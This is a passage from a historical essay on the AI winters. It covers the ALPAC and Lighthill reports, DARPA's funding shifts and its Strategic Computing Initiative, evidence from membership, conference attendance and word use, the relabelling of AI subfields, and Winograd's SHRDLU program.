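The best-documented cuts to AI research affected particular subfields: machine translation after 1966, general-purpose robotics in the 1970s, and large military projects after 1987. The stated reasons were partly technical disappointment and partly political. Sponsors often increased their spending on other AI research in the same years.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

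The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began work in 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA sponsored it, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM. Two of its seven members researched machine translation.

ALPAC (1966) examined the demand for translations, ways of judging their quality, and the abilities of machines and human translators. The committee's chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* (National Academies Press) reports that US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects over the previous ten years. This was more than the government paid for all its translation in one year.

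The committee counted a text as machine translation only if no human translated or edited it. *ALPAC report*, an article by the translation company Pangeanic, quotes the committee's verdict that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". Machine translation followed by human editing took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. *The AI Winter, ALPAC, and an Interesting History*, a blog post with extracts from the report, describes a reading test in physics. People who read unedited machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than those who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

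Slow reading also affected the comparison of costs. A human translation costs more to produce, but a machine translation wastes some of each reader's time. If the human version costs H more, and each reader of the machine version loses time worth e, the human version is cheaper overall when:

number of readers × e > H

According to Pangeanic, the committee found that human translation was cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers. This implies that the time about 20 readers would lose was worth as much as the extra cost of a human translator.

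The committee also thought that early demonstrations had misled sponsors. It found the output of a 1954 experiment by Georgetown University and IBM more readable than that of systems from ten years later. The 1954 programme had translated simple or selected sentences, while the later systems translated ordinary scientific prose.

In its recommendations, which the National Academies Press reproduces, ALPAC still asked the government to fund computational linguistics, including parsing, semantics and experiments in translation. It said sponsors should support this work "as science", whether or not it promised practical translations. It also asked for money to improve human translation, with machine aids where they helped.

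Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years, and that for years afterwards an interest in the subject was "something to keep quiet about". This gave researchers a reason to relabel their work, so a count of papers on "machine translation" could exaggerate the decline. Some projects continued under the old name, notably at Wayne State University.

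This was a deep cut, but other AI research was expanding. ARPA (later DARPA) had increased its funding for Stanford in 1965, and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) opened an AI centre in 1966, according to the US National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Pierce chaired another committee that advised against research on speech understanding, but ARPA began a large speech programme in 1971 anyway.

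### Lighthill's three categories

The Science Research Council was Britain's main sponsor of university science. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, to survey AI. Lighthill had no experience in the field and described his survey as the view of a "lay person" after two months of reading and discussion. He finished it in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies by four other researchers (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*).

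Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A was advanced automation, or replacing people in practical tasks. Category C was using computer models to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he also called "building robots". It covered machines and programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, such as chess programs. His examples show that work in one subfield could fall into more than one category.

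| Subfield | A: automation | B: bridge | C: brain and nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Recognising printed characters | Analysing a scene | Models of the visual cortex |
| Language and speech | Machine translation, speech recognition | Conversation about a table-top world | Models of how people use language |
| Robotics | Factory assembly | Coordinating a mechanical hand and eye | Coordination of movement in animals |
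| Planning and problem-solving | Container packing, industrial planning | Chess, puzzles, stacking blocks | Models of human problem-solving |

Lighthill endorsed categories A and C, although he thought both had disappointed. He called the money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and cited the ALPAC report as evidence that machine translation had failed. He still thought work in both categories could succeed if researchers stayed close to engineers, psychologists or neurobiologists.

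He judged category B much more harshly. Robots needed large amounts of computer time to distinguish everyday objects of very different shapes, and engineers struggled to give them even the coordination that an octopus can learn. The best chess programs played like good amateurs at an English county club. He doubted that the bridge existed, and therefore that AI was a single field.

Lighthill blamed many of these failures on the "combinatorial explosion". If a program considers n alternatives at each of r steps, there are n^r possible sequences. With ten alternatives, five steps give 100,000 sequences and ten steps give 10 billion. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, can reduce the number. A rule that leaves only two promising alternatives at each of the ten steps cuts it to 1,024. But people supply such rules from their own knowledge of the problem, so Lighthill argued that the intelligence was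 theirs and that programs would succeed only in narrow areas.

Lighthill made a partial exception for a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that conversed in English about blocks on a table. He praised it as a contribution to the psychology of language, but pointed out that it needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation about this tiny world.

Lighthill predicted that the field would split. He expected useful work to join engineering or the life sciences, and the research meant to bridge the two to lose prestige and then money. He made no costed recommendations, and the published version leaves out his comments on particular British projects. The report therefore gives reasons for a cut but doesn't show which grants the council refused.

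### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the fullest defence of category B, which he renamed "basic" research. In his view it had its own aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and had produced most of the ideas and programming languages that the other categories used. He also argued that robots were scientifically useful because they had to cope with the real world, and that nobody had realised how messy visual images were until researchers tried to make machines interpret them.

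Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics to deal with it, though nobody could yet know how well these would work. But he thought that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that Britain had too few good researchers to spend £1 million at once. He proposed five to seven years of generous support for the best people instead.

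Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. He argued that AI's by-products could not justify Lighthill's category B, because techniques such as backtracking, in which a program returns to an earlier choice after a failure, did not all originate in AI. But he thought it would be "disastrous" either to refuse AI all support or to give it privileged access to money, because the label covered too many different activities.

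Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted most of the criticism of AI as technology. He thought AI's main value lay in precise, testable theories of thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for the disciplines it would help. Donald Michie, who had founded Edinburgh's AI group, objected that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but not asked for their opinions. Michie compared a research robot to a wind tunnel, which is equipment for testing a theory, and said that Lighthill had mistaken the equipment for the science.

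The American researcher John McCarthy similarly complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many authors but cited no specific papers.

### Edinburgh and the origins of the report

The dispute was also about the laboratory at Edinburgh, which had the most important AI group in Britain. Its researchers wanted the council to pay for an American computer, the PDP-10, so that they could run software from the leading US laboratories. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions that the council was worried about costs.

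In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer, although it presented the report as independent. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticism to his career-long belief that the best research stays closely connected to practical problems. A reviewer with that belief would probably have disliked category B even without the steer. Haigh goes further in *Communications of the ACM*, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

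Agar found it ironic that Lighthill's three categories resemble a diagram Michie had drawn in a 1965 report to the same council. Michie showed the field as a dumbbell, with advanced computing at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the resemblance is so close that Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie, directly or indirectly.

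The AI group at Edinburgh also faced hostility from other departments, which the historian James Fleck, quoted by Agar, attributed to the group's publicity and its emphasis on research over teaching. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" because the university reorganised the subject and moved Michie "to the sidelines". Lighthill had an obvious interest in saying so, but the letter suggests that part of the loss was Michie's loss of influence.

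The effect on British AI was still serious. An overview published with the online copy of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade among British academics and the council. Research continued, but nobody attempted another major programme until 1982. Nine years after mostly agreeing with Lighthill, Needham co-wrote a review that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

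### Military relevance and American robotics

The US Congress restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" use for specific military functions. The rule applied to all defence research, not just AI. The National Research Council identifies it as the Mansfield Amendment, part of Public Law 91-121, and dates it to 19 November 1969. Haigh dates the legislation to 1973 in Communications of the ACM but does not identify the act. The 1969 date is better supported because the Council gives the law's number and the day it passed.

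The Mansfield Amendment passed in 1969, before the Lighthill report and about five years before the usual start date of the first AI winter. The date matters because a law passed in 1973, the year of the report, would look like part of a sudden collapse of confidence in AI. The amendment also had a political purpose, since many people feared during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities. However, some members of Congress did question AI in particular, especially research on chess and checkers.

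The Defense Department transferred several of its basic computing programmes to the NSF, so some researchers changed sponsor without losing support. But the NSF was too small to replace the Defense Department entirely. Between 1976 and 1995, the Defense Department provided about 60% of federal spending on computer science research and the NSF provided 20%, according to a chapter on the National Academies Press website.

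ARPA was already supervising AI more closely. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became head of its computing office and gave AI a formal budget with separate subprogrammes. Researchers had to write more reports and show more tangible results. Yet funding for the laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "cease or even diminish much" in the early 1970s, according to the National Research Council.

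Robotics lost more funding. After the Lighthill report, the Defense Department set up a panel that included prominent AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. George Heilmeier, who later ran DARPA, used the panel's findings. The agency then moved money from robotics to research with a defined military purpose, which especially hurt SRI because it had committed heavily to robots.

The National Research Council takes this account from Fleck, but also quotes the AI researcher Saul Amarel as saying that the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country". Both could be partly right, since DARPA had domestic reasons to favour applied work and might have made the same cut without Lighthill. The council's history relies mostly on publications and interviews and uses little from the agencies' own files, so it can't show which argument persuaded DARPA.

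Even robotics did not lose funding everywhere. Lighthill mentions that Japan had recently announced a £40 million research programme on automating factory assembly. That programme was for industrial robots, whereas British and American sponsors had lost patience with robots as experiments in general intelligence.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA began spending heavily on AI again in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year plan costing about $1 billion. Its managers wanted to combine faster computers with speech recognition, language understanding, vision and expert systems. They chose three demonstrations to interest the armed services: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

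About 60% of the money went to industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies, so the initiative did not simply restore the earlier grants to university laboratories. As Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, managers assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would work on a large scale once computers improved.

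Contractors had difficulty meeting the most visible targets, partly because of the AI itself and partly because they struggled to fit it into larger systems. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI was the most promising technology. The historian Pamela McCorduck writes that he cut it "deeply and brutally". The subfields had different outcomes:

| Part of the initiative | What DARPA did next |
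|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle | Abandoned the main project at the end of 1987 |
| Speech recognition | Continued large-scale funding well into the late 1990s |
| Language | Continued evaluations, and gave a contract for machine-assisted translation in 1991 |
| Vision | Still paid for basic research on understanding images in the mid-1990s |
| Planning and scheduling | Paid for DART, a system for planning military transport, and still supported the subfield in the mid-1990s |

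The transport planner, DART, is the clearest counterexample to the claim that symbolic AI failed in general. US forces used it to move troops and equipment during the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. According to the main American AI association, whose paraphrase the National Research Council repeats, a former director of DARPA later said that DART had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. The association had an interest in promoting AI, but DARPA's continued support for planning also suggests that the agency valued the results.

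The retreat had other causes besides technical problems. Haigh also mentions budget cuts under President Reagan. DARPA then redirected computing research towards high-performance computing, which used powerful machines for numerical problems such as weather modelling. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman write in their history of the initiative, "Numerical processing replaced logical processing as the defining goal." An AI laboratory with good results could therefore lose funding because its sponsor had come to prefer another kind of computing.

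### What the funding figures show

The table shows federal spending on AI from 1984 to 1988, in millions of dollars not adjusted for inflation. It combines the National Research Council's figures for basic and applied research, including Strategic Computing.

| Year | DARPA | Rest of Defense Department | Civilian agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 77.6 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 112.1 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 157.1 |
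| 1986 | 179.0 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 252.0 |
| 1987 | 179.5 | 41.0 | 36.5 | 257.0 |
| 1988 | 187.0 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 274.0 |

The civilian figures combine the NSF with agencies such as NASA and the National Institutes of Health, so the NSF's share was at most $17 million in 1984 and $45 million in 1988.

Federal spending on AI kept growing in the years usually given as the start of the second AI winter, but much more slowly than before. It grew by 60% in 1986, 2% in 1987 and almost 7% in 1988. The total was at its highest in the last year of the data. DARPA supplied 68% of that total, which made American AI unusually dependent on one agency's priorities.

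DARPA also changed the kind of research it supported, which the total does not show. It cut its spending on basic AI research by 18%, from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. Civilian agencies increased theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, which made up for the cut. Strategic Computing added $115 million to federal AI spending in 1988, up from $92 million in 1987.

These numbers seem to contradict McCorduck's account of brutal cuts, but the main reductions could have come in 1989 or later, after the table ends. Budgets take time to change, and if the figures are for fiscal years, 1988 began in October 1987, within months of Schwartz's appointment.

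DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its remaining basic research on AI, fell 37% from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. This is the best budget evidence that AI funding fell during the first years of the preprint record. However, the budget also paid for software, microelectronics and human-computer interfaces, so funding for AI may have fallen by more or less than 37%.

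DARPA was also funding AI under other headings. Its applied programme in intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995, for work that included planning aids, software development and manufacturing. A researcher who could describe a project as decision support might still get funding from it. Nobody can calculate the size of an AI winter simply by joining these figures to the 1984–88 series, because the headings changed.

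### Alvey and the Fifth Generation

Japan's Fifth Generation project helped start the AI spending of the 1980s. Its organisers wanted computers that people could use more naturally, for example by speaking or writing ordinary language. The Stanford researcher Edward Feigenbaum, a leading promoter of expert systems, presented the project to Americans as an economic threat and called for a national programme in response. Politics therefore helped raise funding in the 1980s as well as cut it. Fear of Japanese competition persuaded governments to pay for AI before anyone knew whether expert systems would work on a large scale.

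Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which grew out of the 1982 reviews and ended the caution that followed Lighthill. Its AI section was called "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which described a narrower aim than human-like intelligence. The new name may have helped British researchers win support for work that the council would have distrusted under the old name.

The three national programmes started within a few years of one another and were based on similar hopes for stored knowledge and faster computers. If expert systems proved hard to maintain, sponsors in several countries would learn it at about the same time. That could cause an international downturn even if no government copied another's cuts.

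### Disappointment, politics and the timing of the cuts

The next table sets out the main decisions and the reasons people gave for them.

| Decision | Main losses | Reasons | Work that sponsors kept or favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies after ALPAC, 1966 | Machine translation | Poor quality; human translators cost less | Computational linguistics (ALPAC's advice); AI laboratories |
| US Congress, 1969 | Defence research without a clear military use | Fear of military influence over universities | Applied military research |
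| Science Research Council after Lighthill, 1973 | General-purpose robotics and other bridge research | Weak results; combinatorial explosion; cost and conflict at Edinburgh | Automation and models of the brain |
| DARPA in the 1970s | Robotics, especially at SRI | Doubts about progress; pressure for military relevance | Research with a defined military purpose |
| DARPA from 1987 | The autonomous vehicle and other AI software | Missed targets; budget cuts; new priorities | Speech, language and planning; high-performance computing |

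Machine translation is the clearest case of a field being targeted because its technical results disappointed. The committee could compare a practical product with the work of human translators, and it found the machine output worse and more expensive. Lighthill faced a harder comparison because category B had no agreed product, and his argument depended on a forecast that heuristics would not generalise. Politics better explains the timing of the American shift to applied research, since Congress acted on the military's role in universities before the main reviews of AI.

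A sponsor can also use a real failure to justify a decision it already wants to make. If Haigh is right about Edinburgh, the Science Research Council did this, and in that case the size of the cut is poor evidence of how badly the research had failed. Lighthill's technical criticism could still be correct, and several of the researchers who replied to him accepted part of it.

The funding losses of the 1970s come closest to a winter across several subfields. DARPA moved money out of robotics and ended its speech programme in 1976, while British sponsors turned against general-purpose research. But expert systems were becoming fashionable in the late 1970s, and the three best-funded American laboratories kept most of their money through the early 1970s. Machine translation had lost its American funding years earlier, so a winter that began in 1974 can't have caused that loss.

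The downturn of the late 1980s was broader, because DARPA's change of priorities and the collapse of the expert-systems market affected many of the same people. DARPA still kept funding speech and planning. A laboratory's prospects depended heavily on whether it could show a sponsor a useful result, such as a lower error rate in speech recognition or a faster transport plan. Researchers with long-term projects and no such result were at greater risk of losing funding, whichever subfield they worked in.

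## Membership, attendance and word use: were there two winters?

Most early AI funding went to a few laboratories, so funding records are a poor guide to whether the whole field was shrinking. Counts of society members, conference attendees and word use in print reflect many more people. They show growth through the 1970s and a long decline after 1986, which supports one general winter rather than two. However, most of these counts do not separate the subfields.

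### Growth in the 1970s

Haigh's main evidence against a winter in the 1970s is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI. AI enthusiasts started the group in 1966, and it became the main channel for news and research abstracts. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year the Lighthill report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Membership therefore grew by about 19% a year before the report and about 23% a year after it.

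The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By the end of that period, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. These figures imply that the ACM had about 38,500 members in 1978 and at least 25,700 in 1969, so SIGART's share of the membership rose almost fourfold or more:

- 1969: 620 ÷ 25,700 ≈ 2.4% at most
- 1978: 3,500 ÷ 38,500 ≈ 9.1%

Other evidence also suggests that the field was active during the supposed winter. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) drew nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977. In *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh also counts seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its first conference in 1980, the last year of the supposed winter. Balzer (2005), in *Reflections on the First AAAI Conference*, remembers the field as "blossoming" at the time, though this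 recollection appeared 25 years later in the association's own magazine.

Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and grew steadily until 1980. "Cybernetics" and "automata", two related subjects, became much rarer over the same decade. Most histories describe the mid-1960s as a golden age for AI, so this measure almost reverses the usual chronology.

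### Why some researchers remember a winter

Haigh accepts that some laboratories suffered. He argues in *Communications of the ACM* that any slowdown in DARPA funding did the most harm at a few prominent sites, whose staff and graduates were also the most likely to give keynote talks and write memoirs. A later issue of the *SIGART Bulletin* divided American AI research into these "highly visible sites", many smaller groups, and scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. The smaller groups could grow while the famous laboratories lost funding.

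People at the famous laboratories had good reason to remember the decade as they did. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec told the historian Daniel Crevier that some DARPA staff wanted to teach AI researchers a lesson by cutting their $2 million contracts to almost nothing.

Haigh thinks online summaries have done more than scholarly histories to spread the idea of a winter in the 1970s. The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, so nobody used it during that decade. But Jim Howe of the University of Edinburgh already called the ten years after Lighthill the "AI Winter" in a history of the university's AI research dated 1994, so for Britain, at least, the label seems to have come from someone who lived through the period.

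SIGART's membership measures interest in AI, not funding or research output. Membership nearly tripled from 1973 to 1978, so if total funding had stayed level, the money per member would have fallen by about 65%. Grants would have been much harder to get even if no sponsor had cut its budget. Haigh's account of a growing community and the insiders' memory of scarcity could therefore both be accurate.

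The comparison with the ACM may also overstate AI's growth. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81, an increase of about 20% a year. SIGART's membership grew by about 21% a year from 1969 to 1978. It grew faster than the ACM, an established society with many older members, but only slightly faster than the number of new computer science graduates.

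The membership figures cover only three dates, so growth could have stalled in 1974 or 1975 and resumed when expert systems became fashionable. Haigh calls his two sources "a first step". He suspects, but has not shown, that counts of students, researchers and publications would also reveal steady growth.

A membership list also doesn't show movement between subfields. Peter Hart worked on the robot project at SRI and helped create A*, a method for finding the shortest route. When the project's money ran out, he became known for an expert system for geologists, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. His move took a leading researcher out of robotics but would not necessarily have reduced SIGART's membership.

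The winters of the 1970s therefore seem to have been local, while the field as a whole grew. General-purpose robotics and the Edinburgh laboratory each had one, and machine translation had been in one since 1966. Nothing in SIGART's figures suggests that planning, vision or knowledge representation had one too.

### The warning of 1984

McDermott described an "AI winter" on a panel titled "The Dark Ages of AI" at AAAI's annual conference, which was starting to resemble a trade show. Start-ups were multiplying, large companies were setting up AI groups, and anyone with a few months' experience could find a well-paid job.

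McDermott spoke of a "deep unease" about excessive expectations. He described a worst case in which, within five years, autonomous vehicles had failed and the Japanese government had left computing.

Haigh, in the 2023 lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, sums up what followed as "All that happened by 1989, BUT…". The "but" is important because the prediction that all AI funding would end did not come true. Federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988, and DARPA kept paying for research on speech and planning.

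### The decline after 1986

The table gives the dates that Haigh reports for the later winter in two articles in Communications of the ACM.

| Measure | High point | Low point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | About 1999 | Early 2010s |
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | 1980s | Still falling in 2010 | After 2010 |
| "Expert systems" in books | Late 1980s | Fell faster than "artificial intelligence" in the 1990s | None reported |
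| Turing Awards for AI | Four of the first ten recipients | None from 1995 to 2010 | 2011 |

Conference attendance and the frequency of the term "artificial intelligence" in books both fell after the 1980s boom, but attendance began to recover sooner. It rose from about 1999 to 2010, while the term kept becoming rarer. By 2010, the term was less than a third as frequent as at its peak. Relabelling would produce this pattern, since researchers can return to a conference on vision or robots without calling their work AI.

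Books are also an indirect guide to research, because many are for managers or general readers, who can lose interest in a subject while its specialists keep working. At its peak, the term "expert systems" was as common in print as "artificial intelligence". Much of the rise and fall in the use of "artificial intelligence" may therefore reflect the fortunes of that one subfield, whose failure damaged the reputation of the others.

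Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that the euphoria of the mid-1980s was over by 1993–95 and that there was "continuing concern" about a winter. This is evidence of low morale in the field just as the preprint record began, but it does not identify a shrinking subfield.

The Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, is a poor guide to when a winter began or ended. No AI researcher won it between Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in 1975 and Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy in 1994, a gap that includes the entire expert systems boom. The award also comes long after the work. Judea Pearl published his main book on probabilistic reasoning in 1988 and won in 2011, while Hinton's work on back-propagation dates from 1986 and his award from 2018. The lack of AI winners from 1995 to 2010 therefore reflects the committees' view of older research as well as of the AI of those years.

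### What the attendance figures include

Many charts of conference attendance use figures that the AI Index (2018) collected directly from conference organisers. The figures cover seven large conferences, starting in 1984, and six small ones, starting in 1995. Because they don't go back to the 1970s, they cannot show whether attendance fell in both supposed winters.

The mid-1980s figures include many people who came for business. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, says that the expert systems boom raised attendance at the association's conferences for several years and brought in substantial income, much of it from trade shows and magazine advertising. When the market collapsed, salespeople and customers could have stopped coming without any change in the number of researchers.

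The exact peak year is also uncertain. IJCAI met only in odd-numbered years until 2014, and the 2019 edition of the AI Index fills each missing year with the average attendance of the meetings before and after it. If IJCAI had drawn 5,000 people in 1985 and 3,000 in 1987, the chart would show 4,000 for 1986. If Haigh's combined total uses this method, part of the 1986 peak is an estimate, and "the mid-1980s" would be a safer date.

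Combined attendance can also rise without any new researchers. In the 1980s, AAAI and IJCAI were the dominant AI conferences. By the early 2010s, AI researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, neural networks and vision, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM. Someone who once went only to AAAI might now attend one conference on robots and another on vision, and be counted twice. Attendance may therefore have recovered before the number of researchers did.

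Some organisers could provide only estimates of attendance, according to the AI Index. They also book venues more than a year in advance, so attendance can be limited to well below demand. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) points out that more recent totals include people who attend online. Everyone had to travel in 1986, so a direct comparison with the 2020s exaggerates the growth.

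Figures for individual conferences are more useful for studying subfields. Between 2012 and 2018, attendance grew 4.8-fold at NeurIPS and 6.8-fold at ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. Conferences on symbolic reasoning stayed roughly the same size, so symbolic AI lost share. This fits displacement better than a winter.

Attendance at the general AI conferences is harder to interpret. IJCAI drew 3,015 people in 2019, compared with 13,500 at NeurIPS and 9,227 at the vision conference CVPR. Symbolic researchers dominated IJCAI and AAAI in the 1980s, but the three largest subject areas at AAAI in 2019 were machine learning, language and vision, according to the AI Index. Growth at AAAI therefore does not show that planning or logic was recovering.

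### Teaching and research that continued

University teaching hardly shows a winter. In 1968 the ACM's model curriculum listed AI as one of 22 undergraduate courses and recommended it mainly to master's students. The 1991 version made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student, though with only nine hours of lectures. By the usual dates, this was the middle of the second winter. But curriculum committees react slowly, so the decision may reflect the standing AI had gained during the boom.

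Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped AI courses or that many established professors left the field. He writes in Communications of the ACM that the lack of grants mainly hurt graduate students and junior researchers, which a list of courses would not show.

The content of the courses did change. Haigh studied AI at Manchester in the early 1990s, when the practical work was mostly on symbolic AI and expert systems. Students who started a year later learned about neural networks in their main second-year AI courses. A count of AI courses would not show this shift toward neural networks.

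AI research grew steadily in South Korea, so the winter was not worldwide. Such growth would not show up in English-language books or at conferences based largely in the United States. Haigh adds in Communications of the ACM that most English-language histories treat AI as almost entirely American and British, so there may be other exceptions that historians have not yet found.

### Work under other names

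Avoiding the term AI is not proof of a winter. Buchanan recalls that when the founders of AAAI met in 1979, they considered many other names because "artificial intelligence" was controversial among researchers and "inflammatory to some outside". They kept it partly because no alternative had more support. The name therefore already had critics when the field's prospects were good, just before the expert systems boom.

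Expert systems are the clearest example of relabelling after the boom. In the 1980s, people used the name for almost any program that automated a complex process with encoded rules. Such rules later continued as "business logic" and became central to the new field of network security. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, some AI groups inside companies also kept working under different names. A search for "expert systems" would therefore exaggerate the decline of rule-based programs, though it would correctly show that the market for products with that name had collapsed.

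Many researchers already used the names "pattern recognition" and "machine learning" in the 1950s and 1960s, often in engineering schools. Symbolic AI researchers later kept much of this work out of the field. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, admits that AI's pioneers worked hard at "attacking and excluding" pattern recognition, neural networks and even probability theory. Neural network research was therefore missing from AI textbooks before the second winter began, and the winter gave neural network specialists another reason to stay away from AI.

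Machine learning specialists were still avoiding the AI community in 2011. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference that year, invited them to join its programme committee, but few were interested. The meaning of "AI" has largely reversed since then. Haigh argues that the term covered mainly symbolic AI from the 1970s to the 1990s and now refers mostly to neural networks. Some of AI's apparent recovery in the 2010s is therefore the renewed use of an old name for work that had continued throughout.

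AI's poor reputation also spread to the names of its subfields. Alex Castro told *The Economist* in 2007 that the term "voice recognition", like "artificial intelligence", put investors off. A year earlier, the *Pittsburgh Business Times* reported that some people thought the word "robotics" hurt a company's chances of raising money. Searching for subfield names instead of "AI" therefore only partly avoids the problem of relabelling.

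### The Semantic Web and software agents

*Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes a "forgotten wave" of AI during the later winter. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed adding explicit meaning to web pages so that programs could interpret them. Software agents could then search for information, arrange meetings or buy things for their users.

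The Semantic Web relied on logic and knowledge representation, both central to symbolic AI. Yet the ACM's classification of computing research puts it under information systems. Lassila has suggested that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because of its bad reputation at the time. If so, counts of AI papers from the 2000s would leave out a large project in knowledge representation and make that subfield look weaker than it was.

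Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also studied 16 published charts of AI's history. The charts generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentions the Semantic Web or software agents. They are good evidence of how people remember the period but weak evidence of what happened, because their creators may have copied the usual dates from one another.

More direct evidence comes from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, where Pitkäranta and Hyvönen recorded the number of results for "software agents" in each five-year period.

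| Years | Results |
|---|---|
| 1985–1989 | 39 |
| 1990–1994 | 463 |
| 1995–1999 | 6,320 |
| 2000–2004 | 15,700 |
| 2005–2009 | 16,700 |
| 2010–2014 | 16,300 |
| 2015–2019 | 15,400 |
| 2020–2024 | 13,700 |

The number rose almost 14-fold between the early and late 1990s, while conference attendance was approaching its low. This agrees with the OpenAlex study, in which a theme that included intelligent agents led the field from 1995 to 2004. Google Scholar may cover later papers better than earlier ones, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, so at least one branch of AI grew rapidly during the winter.

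The total for 2020–2024 was only 18% below the peak, but AI publishing as a whole had grown enormously. Work on software agents therefore fell far more as a share of AI publishing than in absolute terms, as we would expect if other topics had displaced it. Newer work may also use different terms, such as "AI agents", for programs built on large language models.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's larger totals are much less reliable. Their search for the Semantic Web found 3.41 million results, almost half the 7.25 million for artificial intelligence. But a similar search for software agents found 5.94 million, about 70 times the sum of the counts in the table. The larger searches probably counted documents that contain both words anywhere in the text. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen call their figures indicative and warn that a search term may have little to do with a document's subject.

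Software agents are only a partial example of relabelling, because many of the researchers stayed within AI. The ACM's classification lists intelligent agents under AI, and the leading AI textbook of 1995, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, used agents as its unifying theme. The Semantic Web is a better example of relabelling, since its papers fall outside the AI category.

Relabelling therefore distorts some subfields more than others. Vision, language and robotics are the easiest to follow, because they had their own conferences. Expert systems and knowledge representation are harder to follow, because much of the later work moved into business software and web research, where few people would look for AI.

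## Case histories: language, speech and expert systems

The histories of language, speech and expert systems are detailed enough to show that each field hit a technical limit before it lost funding or researchers. Language and speech research recovered because a second method was ready to replace the first. Expert systems had no such successor, and most companies that bought them could not keep them going.

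### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, the program that Lighthill praised for conversing about blocks, for his 1971 thesis at MIT. Users typed commands and questions about a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. The table and the robot arm that moved the blocks existed only as a simulation on a screen. Replies took 10 to 15 seconds on average, according to Winograd's *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973).

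One command in Winograd's sample conversation was "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". This could mean putting a pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or putting the pyramid on top of a block that is in the box. SHRDLU checked both readings against its list of facts about the scene. The first did not fit, so it carried out the second.

To make such comparisons, SHRDLU turned each description into a small search program. "A red cube which supports a pyramid" became a search for two objects, X and Y, that met five conditions:

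- X is a block.
- X is red.
- X has sides of equal length.
- Y is a pyramid.
- X supports Y.

If the program tried a red cube with nothing on it, the last condition failed and it went back to try another cube. Actions worked similarly. To grasp one block while holding another, SHRDLU first had to put down the one it held, which meant finding an empty space on the table and moving the arm there. It kept a record of these goals, so if a user asked why it had moved a block, it could reply with the goal that required the move.

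This method needs a complete description of the world under discussion. Winograd illustrated the problem with a sentence about Sam and Bill, who hoped to take some girls to the cinema, "but they didn't have any money". Readers know "they" means Sam and Bill because the person who invites someone usually pays. To work this out, a program would need a rule about invitations, and it would need further rules for every other custom people might mention. Winograd thought trying to supply all this knowledge would be "folly", and chose the blocks to avoid it.

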